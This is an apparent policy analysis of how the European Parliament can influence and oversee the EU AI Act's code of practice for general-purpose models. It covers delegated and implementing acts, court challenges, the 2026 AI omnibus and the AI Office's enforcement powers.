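MEPs' strongest claim to have influenced the code concerns fundamental rights. The chairs had moved these risks to the optional list in March. After the negotiators protested, the chairs made every company start from a list that includes them. Civil society groups were asking for the same thing, and CDT had published its detailed critique a week before the negotiators wrote. But those groups had taken part in the earlier rounds without preventing the March change. The protest from people who had negotiated the law on both sides was new,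 and the Commission would have found it awkward to approve a code that they all publicly rejected.

But the chairs did not accept the negotiators' reading of the Act. In their statement on the final text, they described "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the rules on systemic risk. They asked the Commission to state clearly that those rules apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". If the Commission enforced the code that way, companies would still have to list discrimination as a possible risk, but most could remove it from the list without testing for it.

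## What Parliament can and cannot block

The Commission could adopt the chairs' narrow reading of systemic risk in guidelines, on which Parliament has no vote. But to exempt some models from the systemic-risk rules by raising the 10^25 threshold, it would need a delegated act, which Parliament can veto. Either step could reduce what developers have to do, so Parliament's power to block a reduction depends on which instrument the Commission uses.

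Parliament's formal power over the main instruments for general-purpose models is as follows:

| Instrument | Example | What Parliament can do |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Changing the 10^25 threshold or the criteria for designating a model | Veto it within three months, or six if extended, by a majority of all MEPs; revoke the power |
| Implementing act | Common rules for providers if a code is inadequate | State that the draft exceeds the Commission's powers; the Commission may adopt it anyway |
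| Approval of a code by implementing act (possible until July 2026) | None; the Commission did not use this power for the code | Same as for other implementing acts |
| Assessment of a code | The finding of 1 August 2025 that the code is adequate | No vote |
| Guidelines | Which models and companies the rules cover | No vote |
| Harmonised standard | None requested yet | Object formally; the Commission decides |
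| Decision on one model or company | Designation of a model, or a fine | No vote |

### Delegated acts

Four of the Act's delegated powers concern general-purpose models (European Commission, *Article 97*). The Commission can change the computing threshold and add other benchmarks, update the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk, set methods for measuring training compute and energy use, and amend the lists of documentation that providers must keep.

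Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, it must notify Parliament and the Council at the same time. Either can object within three months, and either can extend the period by another three. The act enters into force only if neither objects. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), an objection by Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, so abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against the objection.

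That threshold is hard to reach, but Parliament has met it. In September 2016 it rejected the Commission's rules on information sheets for retail investors by 602 votes to 4. But in July 2022, MEPs who wanted to stop the Commission from classing some gas and nuclear investments as sustainable got 278 of the 353 votes they needed.

Parliament can veto a delegated act but can't amend it, though a credible threat of a veto may persuade the Commission to change it. Parliament also can't make the Commission adopt a delegated act. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, MEPs may want a threshold below 10^25, but they have nothing to veto until the Commission acts. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, according to the European Commission.

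Parliament can also revoke a delegation at any time. Delegated acts already in force would remain, but the threshold could then be updated only by a new law, so revocation makes sense only if MEPs have lost all trust in how the Commission uses the power. The delegations for general-purpose models run for five years from 1 August 2024. They renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the end, by about the start of May 2029. The Commission has to report on its use of the powers about six months before that deadline.

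MEPs may gain more from their access to the preparatory work. Article 97 requires the Commission to consult experts from the member states. Under a 2016 agreement between the institutions, Parliament receives the same documents at the same time as those experts, and its own experts can attend the Commission's meetings with them. The co-legislators restated this in recital 45 of the omnibus, as published by the Council of the EU. Parliament had no comparable right while the chairs were drafting the code, and depended on invitations and briefings.

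The omnibus created another potentially important delegated power. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products because other EU laws protect people at least as well. Parliament will be able to veto this delegated act, so it has a stronger formal position on AI in products such as lifts and toys than on the code of practice for the most capable models.

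### Implementing acts

Article 98 sends implementing acts to a committee of member-state representatives, under the general rules in Regulation 182/2011. In the examination procedure, which applies here, the committee votes by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If such a majority votes against a draft, the Commission can't adopt it, though it can amend the text or take it to an appeal committee. If there is no majority either way, the Commission can usually adopt the draft.

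Parliament has no seat on the committee. It receives the agendas, the drafts and the results of votes, and it can state at any time that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers under the law. The Commission must then review the draft and tell Parliament whether it will keep, amend or withdraw it, but it may keep the draft unchanged.

The record on genetically modified crops shows how little Parliament's right of scrutiny can achieve. Parliament has adopted dozens of resolutions objecting to draft authorisations since 2015, and the Commission has generally authorised the crops anyway. The right also doesn't cover an MEP's complaint that a draft is too weak if the draft is within the Commission's powers.

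In March 2025, the negotiators asked Virkkunen to reject the code if it was bad. Common rules in an implementing act, the alternative to a code, would have bound every provider, including Meta, and Parliament could have challenged them in court. But the Commission would have written them with the member states, and Parliament would have had only slightly more say over them than it had over the code.

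### The approval that never came

The code could have become part of an implementing act. Under the 2024 wording of Article 56(6), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, approval was a separate, second step after the assessment by the AI Office and the AI Board.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission took only the first step, issuing an opinion on the code. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission noted that the code had no formal performance indicators but considered the reporting commitments good enough for the time being. That month, Marcelin and Apraxine still described approval by implementing act as a possible next step, which a committee of member states could reject by qualified majority.

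The legal scholar Martin Ebers had expected the Commission to approve the code by implementing act. In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, April 2025), he wrote that the code would take effect only with that approval. This turned out to be wrong, since companies signed the code and the Commission relied on it without an implementing act.

Ebers also disagreed with the negotiators about the third draft. He thought it added duties that the Act did not contain, such as outside risk assessment and checks on how others had collected copyrighted data, while the negotiators thought it removed some of the Act's duties. His main legal point would have supported either objection. The Court of Justice has held that an implementing act may neither amend nor supplement a law, even in its non-essential elements. So if the Commission had formally approved a code that added or removed duties,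 Parliament could have objected that the Commission had exceeded its powers and then asked the Court to annul the approval.

Because the Commission only assessed the code and did not approve it, Parliament had neither opportunity. Assessment was quick and convenient, but it was also the route with the least outside control. There is no sign that the Commission chose it to avoid Parliament. The Act did not require approval, and the three weeks between the final code and the date the duties began to apply would have been very tight for a committee procedure.

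The omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, removed the power to approve a code and changed who assesses codes. The AI Office and the Board used to share the assessment, but the Commission now carries it out alone, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". The member states therefore also lost some formal influence.

Parliament voted for all this. According to the Council of the EU, it adopted the compromise text without any other amendments, based on a report by McNamara and the Swedish MEP Arba Kokalari. Parliament lost little, because it had never been able to veto an approval, and MEPs who found the code too weak may not have wanted the Commission to give it general validity. But Parliament did give up the kind of act that would have been easiest to challenge in court.

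Under the EU's regulation on standardisation, Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard doesn't meet the requirements it is supposed to cover. This isn't a veto, but the Commission must then decide whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the standard, after consulting a committee of member states. The first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. As long as providers of general-purpose models have only a code, MEPs have no equivalent procedure for objecting to it.

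### Guidelines

The Commission can issue guidelines without anyone's approval. In July 2025, a week after the code, it published guidelines on general-purpose models. They cover when a model counts as general-purpose, when it has systemic risk and who counts as its provider.

Parts of the guidelines are close to rule-making, because they set numbers that help decide which companies have duties under the Act. The guidelines use training compute of 10^23 floating-point operations, together with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. They also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Parliament had no vote on the 10^23 threshold, although it could have vetoed a change to the 10^25 one.

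There is a decent argument for leaving such things to guidelines. Companies needed to know within weeks whether the rules applied to them, and the Commission can revise a guideline much faster than a delegated act if the threshold turns out to be wrong. A company that disagrees can also argue before the Court that the Commission has misread the Act, whereas a threshold in a delegated act would bind the company.

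More interpretation now takes place among the signatories. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure that companies apply the code coherently. Its agreements could affect how companies understand a vague measure, and Parliament has no formal role in the taskforce.

### Could Parliament have gone to court?

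Under Article 263 TFEU, Parliament can ask the Court of Justice to annul a Commission act. It is one of the institutions that can sue without showing that the act affects them, which a company or citizen usually has to do. In practice, Parliament's legal affairs committee recommends an action and its president files it. The eight negotiators could not have sued on their own and would have needed Parliament's backing, including that of many members who already thought the code was too strict.

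Parliament has two months to sue over an act, counted from its publication or notification or from the day Parliament learned of it, plus ten days that the Court's rules add for distance. For the Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025, this period ended in mid-October, and Parliament is not known to have sued. It would get another chance if the Commission assessed a substantially revised code. That could happen in 2027, as the AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years.

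Parliament could not sue over the code itself, because independent experts wrote it and the Court reviews acts of EU institutions and bodies. The obvious target was the Commission's opinion that the code was adequate. The hardest question is whether the Court would review that opinion at all.

#### Belgium v Commission

The main precedent is Belgium v Commission (C-16/16 P), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018). In 2014 the Commission had recommended ways for member states to protect consumers of online gambling. Belgium thought the recommendation was a disguised attempt to harmonise gambling law and asked the EU courts to annul it. The General Court, which heard the case first, refused to examine the substance because the recommendation had no binding effects. Belgium appealed and lost.

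The Court started from Article 263 of the treaties, which excludes "recommendations and opinions" from review, and Article 288, which provides that they have no binding force. It read the treaties as giving the institutions a separate power "to exhort and to persuade". Belgium had argued that judges should at least check whether the Commission had respected the principle of balance between the institutions. The Court disagreed and held that even an alleged breach of such a principle doesn't make a non-binding act reviewable.

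Parliament's most natural complaint would be that the Commission let others rewrite a law without consulting Parliament. But under Belgium v Commission, Parliament would first have to show that the opinion had binding legal effects.

The Court did leave an exception for recommendations that are not genuine. Judges look beyond an act's label to its substance, including its content, its context and the powers of the institution that adopted it. In the gambling case, the General Court had found mostly non-mandatory wording, no sign that the Commission intended to bind anyone, and an express statement that member states remained free to regulate.

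#### Applying the test to the code

Most of the evidence suggests the same result for the Commission's opinion. The Commission states that the code "does not impose obligations". A company can refuse to sign it and can withdraw its signature at any time. Parliament and the Council themselves wrote in the omnibus that codes have "limited legal effect", which a Commission lawyer would cite against Parliament.

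Signing the code still affects how the Commission enforces the Act. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. It says companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models. It also expects them to explain how they comply with the Act, for example with a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with those in the code. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine.

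Parliament's best argument would be that the opinion changes what a provider can rely on. Recital 41 of the omnibus links the right to rely on a code to the Commission's finding that the code is adequate. On this view, the opinion is more than advice because it decides whether providers have an officially recognised way to show compliance. The Commission could answer that providers must still comply with the Act and that it can still find a signatory in breach. Parliament's argument is respectable, but the Court would probably side with the Commission.

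Some older case law supports Parliament. In France v Commission (C-303/90), in 1991, the Court annulled a "code of conduct" on reporting irregularities in EU funds because it added new duties, though the Commission had presented it as an explanation of existing ones. But that code imposed more on member states than the law did, whereas the MEPs complained that the AI code required too little of companies. A voluntary text can't repeal Article 55, so the Commission could say that the AI code hadn't removed any legal duties.

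Bobek (2017), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek*, proposed a more generous test in the gambling case. An advocate general advises the Court before it decides, and Bobek thought the judges should hear Belgium's case. His test was whether the people addressed could reasonably conclude that they ought to change their behaviour. The Commission's opinion on the code might well have passed, given what happens to companies that don't sign. The Court chose the stricter test, but Bobek's criticism has become more relevant as the Commission relies on voluntary texts in areas with few practical alternatives.

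#### Essential elements and the Frontex case

In their March letter, the negotiators cited Parliament v Council (C-355/10), which Parliament won in 2012. The case concerned rules for sea operations coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The Council had adopted the rules in 2010 as a measure to supplement the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border controls. They allowed border guards to stop, search and seize ships and take the people on board to a country outside the EU. They also covered rescues and where the guards should put rescued people ashore.

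Parliament had failed to block the measure under the procedure then in force, so it sued. The Council argued that Parliament should have used its veto and could not now go to court. The judges ruled that a missed veto doesn't prevent Parliament from suing, which is reassuring given how hard it is to assemble a majority of all members.

The Court held that only the legislature may settle the essential elements of a law, meaning the rules that require political choices and the weighing of conflicting interests. Giving border guards coercive powers was such a choice, particularly because it could interfere seriously with the rights of the people on the ships. The Court annulled the whole measure but left it in force until the EU replaced it. Parliament and the Council adopted a regulation on the subject in 2014.

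One part of the judgment helps the MEPs more than they said. The Council had called the rules on rescue and disembarkation "non-binding guidelines", but the Court disregarded that label because the guidelines had to form part of the plan for each operation and participants had to follow that plan. A court could likewise disregard the word "voluntary" if the Commission in practice required companies to follow the code.

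The Frontex rules differ from the code in three other ways. The Council adopted them as a binding measure, while the code is a text by independent experts on which the Commission has published an opinion. The rules gave border guards power over people who had no choice in the matter, but companies can decline to sign the code. The rules also added something to the law, whereas the negotiators objected to an omission from the code, and Article 55 of the AI Act still requires providers to deal with systemic risks whether or not the code mentions them.

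The complaint about political choices still has some merit. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis of the code's second draft, argues that ambiguities in the Act give the AI Office substantial discretion and that the code therefore contains "hidden policy choices". The decision that every company must assess cyberattacks, but may dismiss discrimination after some analysis, looks like one of them, because it involves weighing people's rights against the costs to companies. But the co-legislators left room for such choices when they asked, in Article 56, for a code that would identify the types of systemic risk. A judge might wonder why they didn't write the list themselves if they considered it essential.

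The Court has also held that whether an element is essential depends on objective factors that judges can review, so the recollections of eight negotiators would carry little weight.

If the Court did agree to review the opinion, Parliament could make the simpler argument that the Commission had misread the definition of systemic risk and so wrongly found that the code covered Article 55. The judges could then settle the dispute over "high-impact capabilities". Winning might still disappoint MEPs, because the Court could annul the finding that the code was adequate but couldn't add a test for discrimination. Until the Commission found a code adequate again, companies would have only the Act's general wording to follow.

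#### The indirect route

The Court of Justice can also review non-binding acts when a national court asks it to. *Judicial Review of EU Soft Law* (Hubkova, 2021) examines one such case, BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka (C-501/18). A bank customer had sued the Bulgarian central bank for damages, and the national court asked about a recommendation from the European Banking Authority. The Court found part of the recommendation invalid, the first time it had done so for a non-binding act, and confirmed that the national court had to take the recommendation into account. Hubkova calls this a revolutionary step that "has not fully happened".

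The same could happen with the code. A job applicant who sues over a biased recruitment tool might argue that the developer should have tested its model, and the developer might answer that it followed a code the Commission had found adequate. The national court could then ask the Court of Justice whether that finding was valid. Parliament couldn't start such a case, but since a 2024 reform it can submit observations in references where it sees a particular interest.

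This route would be slow and depend on chance. Only the Commission enforces the duties for general-purpose models, so few disputes about them will reach national courts. A company fined by the Commission can challenge the fine at the EU's General Court, but it would be unlikely to argue that the code was too lenient.

### Budget and discharge

Parliament has more power over the Commission as a whole than over the code. It adopts the EU's annual budget with the Council, and it can try to increase the AI Office's funding or put some of the Commission's money in a reserve until the Commission meets a condition.

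Parliament's budget powers give it less control over the AI Office than over an agency. ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, has its own budget and staff plan. The European Data Protection Supervisor has a separate section of the EU budget, so when Parliament helped it get more staff for its tasks under the AI Act, MEPs could see where the posts went. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which can move officials between departments. MEPs can vote money for the Commission's work on AI and later find that much of it has gone to promoting the technology, which is also one of the AI Office's tasks.

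A recital in the omnibus is slightly more specific about staff than the general sentence on resources that the co-legislators added to Article 64. In the compromise text reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the recital calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise but gives no figure. MEPs can cite the recital in budget talks, but they would still have to find the money.

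The threat to withhold money is also awkward to use. Most MEPs who criticise the AI Office want it to enforce the Act more strictly, but cutting its funds would leave it with fewer people to investigate companies. A targeted reserve in another part of the Commission's budget would do less harm, but the Council would have to support it, or at least not oppose it, for it to get into the final budget.

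After each financial year, Parliament also decides whether to grant the Commission discharge, which means approving how it spent the budget. The Commission must provide any necessary information that Parliament requests for this purpose. This right to information is stronger than the working group's, but it concerns spending. An MEP could use it to ask how many posts the AI Office filled or what it paid outside evaluators. It would be much less useful for finding out why the chairs dropped a measure from the code.

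Agencies receive a separate discharge, so their directors have to defend their own accounts, but the AI Office's spending is a small part of the Commission's. Discharge also comes late, with a vote on the 2025 budget due in spring 2027. Refusing it has no automatic legal consequence. Parliament refused discharge for the 1996 budget in December 1998, and the Commission resigned three months later, but only after an independent report on fraud and favouritism.

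### Censure and committees of inquiry

Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign by passing a motion of censure. The motion needs two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of a majority of all MEPs. If every MEP voted, 480 would have to support it. No motion of censure has ever passed. On 10 July 2025, the day the code came out, Parliament voted 360 to 175 against a motion over Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's handling of vaccine purchases.

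Parliament is unlikely to bring down a Commission over the wording of a code of practice, and it can't censure a single commissioner. It can ask the Commission's president to dismiss one, and the president must either do so or explain the refusal. MEPs could in theory have asked for Virkkunen's dismissal, but the March letter was friendly in tone and addressed her as someone who might still fix the problem.

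A committee of inquiry is more realistic, since 180 MEPs are enough to request one. Such a committee could have investigated the complaint that most providers had reportedly seen the whole final draft before Parliament did, since the complaint concerned how the Commission had handled the process.

Parliament used such a committee after Volkswagen was caught cheating on emissions tests. In 2017 it concluded that the Commission and the member states had committed maladministration, partly by delaying better tests for cars. The case is clearly similar to AI, because regulators relied on technical procedures that few outsiders understood and had far less expertise than the industry. But that inquiry began after a scandal, and it would have been harder to persuade 180 MEPs to investigate an unfinished code.

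These committees also have weaker powers than those of many national parliaments. They can ask for documents and invite witnesses, but they can't punish a company that refuses to cooperate, and the institutions can withhold material on grounds of secrecy. Parliament has wanted stronger powers for more than a decade, but under the treaties it needs the consent of the Council and the Commission, which have little reason to make themselves easier to investigate.

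### Reports under Article 112

Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the Act and send its findings to Parliament and the Council. As adopted in 2024, the article calls for a yearly review of the banned practices and the list of high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must report on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and on progress with standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models. By 2 August 2029, it must evaluate the whole Act and assess whether the EU needs an AI agency.

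The reviews can lead to changes. When the co-legislators added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, they cited the Article 112 duty to keep the banned practices under review. But Article 112 does not require a separate report to Parliament on the code of practice for general-purpose models.

The dates are also late for a fast-moving technology. By August 2028, the Commission will have been able to fine providers for two years, and companies will probably have released several generations of models. If MEPs wait for the report to learn whether the AI Office has enough staff, they will miss two annual budgets in which they could have addressed any shortage.

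The Commission is legally bound to deliver these reports. If it misses a deadline, Parliament can call on it to act. If it still does nothing after two months, Parliament can sue it for failure to act. Sweden brought such a case over the Commission's overdue criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals and won in 2015, with Parliament's support.

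## Amending the Act as a means of influence

The Commission could declare the code adequate without asking Parliament, but it needed Parliament's vote to change a date in the AI Act. The rules on high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards companies needed in order to comply were late. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus to postpone the rules, and the original dates would stand unless MEPs voted for it.

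Amending the Act gave Parliament much more leverage than it had in the working group. MEPs used most of that leverage on the rules for AI systems. They accepted the Commission's proposal on the code almost unchanged, although they had criticised the code for a year.

### The overseer as rapporteur

In January 2026 McNamara, the working group's co-chair, became LIBE's rapporteur on the omnibus. IMCO's rapporteur, Arba Kokalari (European People's Party, Sweden), also belonged to the group, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). Kokalari promised to tackle "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules". The Irish news site Gript reported that McNamara wanted amendments to "genuinely simplify implementation without weakening the Act's core safeguards".

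McNamara already knew from the working group's meetings what was causing problems for the high-risk rules. In their report, he and Kokalari justified the delay by citing late standards and guidelines and unfinished supervisory structures, according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*. Parliament's amendments on the AI Office's staff and its contacts with developers also addressed complaints MEPs had made while monitoring the Act, though it isn't clear who suggested these amendments.

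The two roles conflict. An overseer can insist that the Commission and the member states catch up when they are late, but a rapporteur needs a majority in Parliament and a deal with the Council, and postponing the deadline is the easiest way to get both. A later deadline also spares the Commission and the member states the consequences of being late. McNamara now helps to monitor a law that he amended, so if one of his clauses works badly, he has some incentive to blame the AI Office.

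McNamara had been open to a delay before he became rapporteur. Duball, in *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*, quotes him as telling a 2025 conference that "a delay is acceptable", but that a long one could deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work". At the time, the Commission was considering a pause for some of the rules on general-purpose models because the code was late. Those rules kept their dates, and the omnibus instead set a fairly long delay of 12 to 16 months for the high-risk rules.

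McNamara also had to share the work with Kokalari. Their first draft contained only what they could agree on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*. Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* described the changes as minor, with "no real brake" on the Commission's ambitions. Shadow rapporteurs from other groups then proposed their own amendments.

### The votes

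IMCO and LIBE adopted Parliament's position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. On 26 March the full Parliament backed it by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Parliament's negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May. The committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026).

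On 16 June the European Parliament adopted the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The text postpones the high-risk rules and bans "nudifier" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent. McNamara had raised the idea of such a ban when he was appointed.

The deal was less popular than Parliament's own position. It got 146 fewer votes, while abstentions rose by 151 and votes against by only 12. The totals don't show why, but many MEPs may have disliked the compromise without wanting the old deadline to return seven weeks later. The abstentions didn't affect the result because the text needed only a majority of the votes cast.

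### The AI Office's powers

The table compares the Commission's proposal, the position of the European Parliament's committees, and the adopted law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). The Council's main contribution concerned the second row.

| Point | Commission's proposal | Parliament's position | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems built on a general-purpose model by the same provider | AI Office supervises them, except in regulated products | Also excludes critical infrastructure | AI Office alone supervises them, including within a group of companies, with more exceptions |
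| The AI Office's powers over these systems | Commission specifies them in an implementing act | The same, according to the recital | Set out in the law |
| The AI Office's resources | No provision | Adequate resources and permanent expert staff; AI Board assesses needs | Adequate resources; staff mentioned in a recital |
| Records of contacts with developers | No provision | AI Office should keep them, according to a recital | No provision |
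| Assessment of codes for general-purpose models | By the Commission, considering the AI Board's opinion | Also considering other authorities' opinions | As proposed |

The first row affects products such as chatbots. If a company develops both a model and the chatbot that runs on it, the AI Office now supervises both, even if two different subsidiaries developed them. A national authority still supervises a small firm that builds recruitment software on another company's model.

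Parliament's exception for critical infrastructure made it into the law, along with others for the administration of justice and for certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office is also solely responsible for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National parliaments can question their ministers about national authorities, but the European Parliament is now the main place to hold the AI Office to account for all the systems it alone supervises.

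The Commission wanted to specify the AI Office's powers over AI systems, including the power to impose fines, in an implementing act, which Parliament cannot veto (second row). Parliament's amendment to the relevant recital only corrected a grammatical mistake, which is surprising given how much MEPs had complained about leaving political choices to others.

The member states did more to limit the Commission's discretion over those powers. They added articles on how the AI Office may request information and inspect companies, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. Their first compromise required the AI Office to open proceedings if it reasonably suspected a breach, but their second only allowed it to do so.

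The adopted law follows the second version. It also allows the AI Office to enter business premises, copy records and order companies to give access to their systems. The Office can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. In recital 33, the co-legislators describe some of these rules as "essential elements", the legal term the negotiators had used in their March 2025 letter. In this case the legislature settled them itself, mainly because of the Council.

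One of the new articles should help MEPs by requiring the AI Office to publish its decisions when it finds a breach, imposes a fine, accepts binding commitments from a company or closes a case without finding a breach. MEPs can then ask why the Office did not penalise a particular company. But the Office doesn't have to publish a decision to open an investigation. The new articles also apply only to AI systems, and the co-legislators did not change the Act's separate articles on enforcing the rules for models.

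National authorities got a stronger right than MEPs did. If one of them has good reason to suspect that a system under the AI Office's supervision breaks the law, it can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must reply within four months, either saying that it will use its powers or explaining why it won't. An MEP can make the same request in a written question, but the omnibus doesn't oblige the Commission to give reasons for not acting against a company.

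### Resources, records and reports

Parliament wanted the law to require the AI Office to have enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The negotiators moved this to a recital and kept only the general promise of adequate resources in the article. They also dropped the AI Board's assessment of what the office needed. This was probably the more serious loss, because an assessment by the member states could have given MEPs a figure to cite in budget talks.

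The AI Office did get the right to recover the full cost of its supervision, including staff time, from companies that break the rules on AI systems. This could help in expensive cases, but the money comes only after the office has found a breach, so it doesn't pay for the experts needed to find one.

The amendment on records was the most closely related to MEPs' experience with the code. Parliament wanted the AI Office to keep organised records of its communications with providers and deployers of models with systemic risk. Such records could have helped to settle complaints like the one in July 2025 about providers' early access to the code's final draft. But Parliament put the amendment in a recital about product testing, where it could not create a duty, and did not ask for a right to see the records. The adopted law doesn't mention them.

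The omnibus created no new duty to report to Parliament on the AI Office's work. The co-legislators left Article 112 unchanged, so the Commission's report on whether the office has enough powers and resources is still not due until August 2028. They also did nothing to make the office independent of the Commission, although in Article 77 they protected the independence of national bodies that enforce fundamental rights.

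A clause on independence might not have helped MEPs. An independent agency could resist pressure from Parliament as well as from commissioners who worry about trade or competitiveness. As things stand, MEPs can hold the commissioner responsible for the AI Office's decisions.

### Codes of practice and duties for models

The adopted Article 56(6), on assessing codes for general-purpose models, matches the Commission's proposal word for word. Parliament had asked for one change, that the Commission also consider the opinions of "other relevant competent authorities", but the negotiators dropped it. Even Parliament's version gave MEPs no role. They could have asked to see drafts at the same time as providers or to hold a hearing before the Commission's assessment, but the committees proposed neither.

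Parliament had more success with codes on labelling AI-generated content. Under the proposal, the Commission "may" assess whether such a code is adequate. Parliament changed this to "shall", and the word stayed in the final text.

The committees also proposed no change to the definition of systemic risk or to the duties in Articles 51 to 55. They could have tried to settle the March 2025 dispute by adding one sentence requiring providers to assess risks to fundamental rights. They may have had good reason not to. Reopening the definition could have allowed other MEPs or the member states to write the chairs' narrower reading into it, and most of the leading developers had just signed a code based on the existing text.

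Parliament tried to give model developers one more duty. A developer whose model was built into another company's high-risk system would have had to give that company technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and provide reasonable access for testing. This could have helped the small recruitment software firm, which can't find the causes of bias in someone else's model without the developer's help. It also fitted Benifei's complaint in February 2025 that such firms might learn too little about the models they used.

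The final text keeps the list but applies it to companies whose AI systems others turn into high-risk ones. A different paragraph, Article 25(4), covers model developers and now expressly mentions AI models. The developer and the recruitment firm must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. Authorities can fine companies that break this rule. The duty is part of the postponed high-risk rules, so it won't apply until December 2027. A small firm will still have to negotiate with a much larger company then, but it will be able to point to the law.

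### More control or a weaker Act

The omnibus arguably gave the legislature back some control over implementation. The best evidence is how Parliament and the Council changed the Commission's plan for delaying the high-risk rules. The Commission wanted to decide itself when enough standards and guidance were available. The rules would then have applied 6 or 12 months after its decision, depending on the type of system, and by 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 at the latest. Both co-legislators wanted fixed dates instead, as Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, and the omnibus set them.

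The fixed dates are the same as the latest possible dates in the Commission's proposal. The drawback is that companies get the full delay even if the standards are ready early, whereas the proposal would have let the rules apply sooner in that case. But companies now know when they have to comply, and the Commission can't postpone the date by preparing slowly.

The co-legislators also kept a public register that the Commission wanted to shrink. Under the Commission's proposal, companies would no longer have had to register systems used in high-risk areas that they judged to pose no significant risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council of the European Union's February draft, restored the duty in a simpler form, and Parliament adopted nearly the same wording in March. Without this duty, outsiders would have found it much harder to check whether companies were exempting themselves too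 easily.

Reopening the Act can also be read as weakening a text that Parliament had defended. The research institute BISI, in *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*, warns of softer enforcement, partly because it says small companies get 30 days to correct a breach before any fine, but the adopted law contains no such grace period. The delay to the high-risk rules is a better argument, because a job applicant whom a biased recruitment tool marks down has to wait another 16 months for those rules to apply.

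In its March position, Parliament itself proposed to weaken the Act further in one respect, by removing AI in all regulated products, including medical devices and toys, from most of the Act's direct requirements and regulating it under the laws on those products instead. The final text does this only for machinery. For other products, it gives the Commission a new delegated power to limit particular requirements.

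That delegated power seems to have emerged in the trilogue. In the negotiators' table of 8 May, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the recital explaining it appears in the draft agreement but not in the positions of the Commission, Parliament or the Council. In July 2025, MEPs had accused the Commission of allowing important late changes to the code without consulting them. Parliament's own negotiators then agreed to an important late change in private, but MEPs had almost six weeks to read this one and could have voted it down.

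## Overseeing enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, six days after the omnibus took effect. Before the code came out in July 2025, MEPs had argued about what it should require. They now need to know whether the AI Office makes companies comply with it. This is harder to follow than the drafting was, because the chairs published their drafts but the Commission keeps its case files confidential.

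### From an information request to a fine

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. The AI Office handles most of the enforcement, and the Commission decides on fines.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send one |
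| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, if necessary with access to the source code | The AI Office consults the AI Board first |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | Tell a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model | A provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider can answer the preliminary findings, and the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

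Parliament has no part in any of these steps.

The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules without first evaluating the company's model. But it can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the AI Office lacks the staff to evaluate a model properly, the Commission cannot require the company to reduce the risk.

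All the enforcement steps that had become public by late November 2026 were information requests. The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He takes the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documentation ready, and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply.

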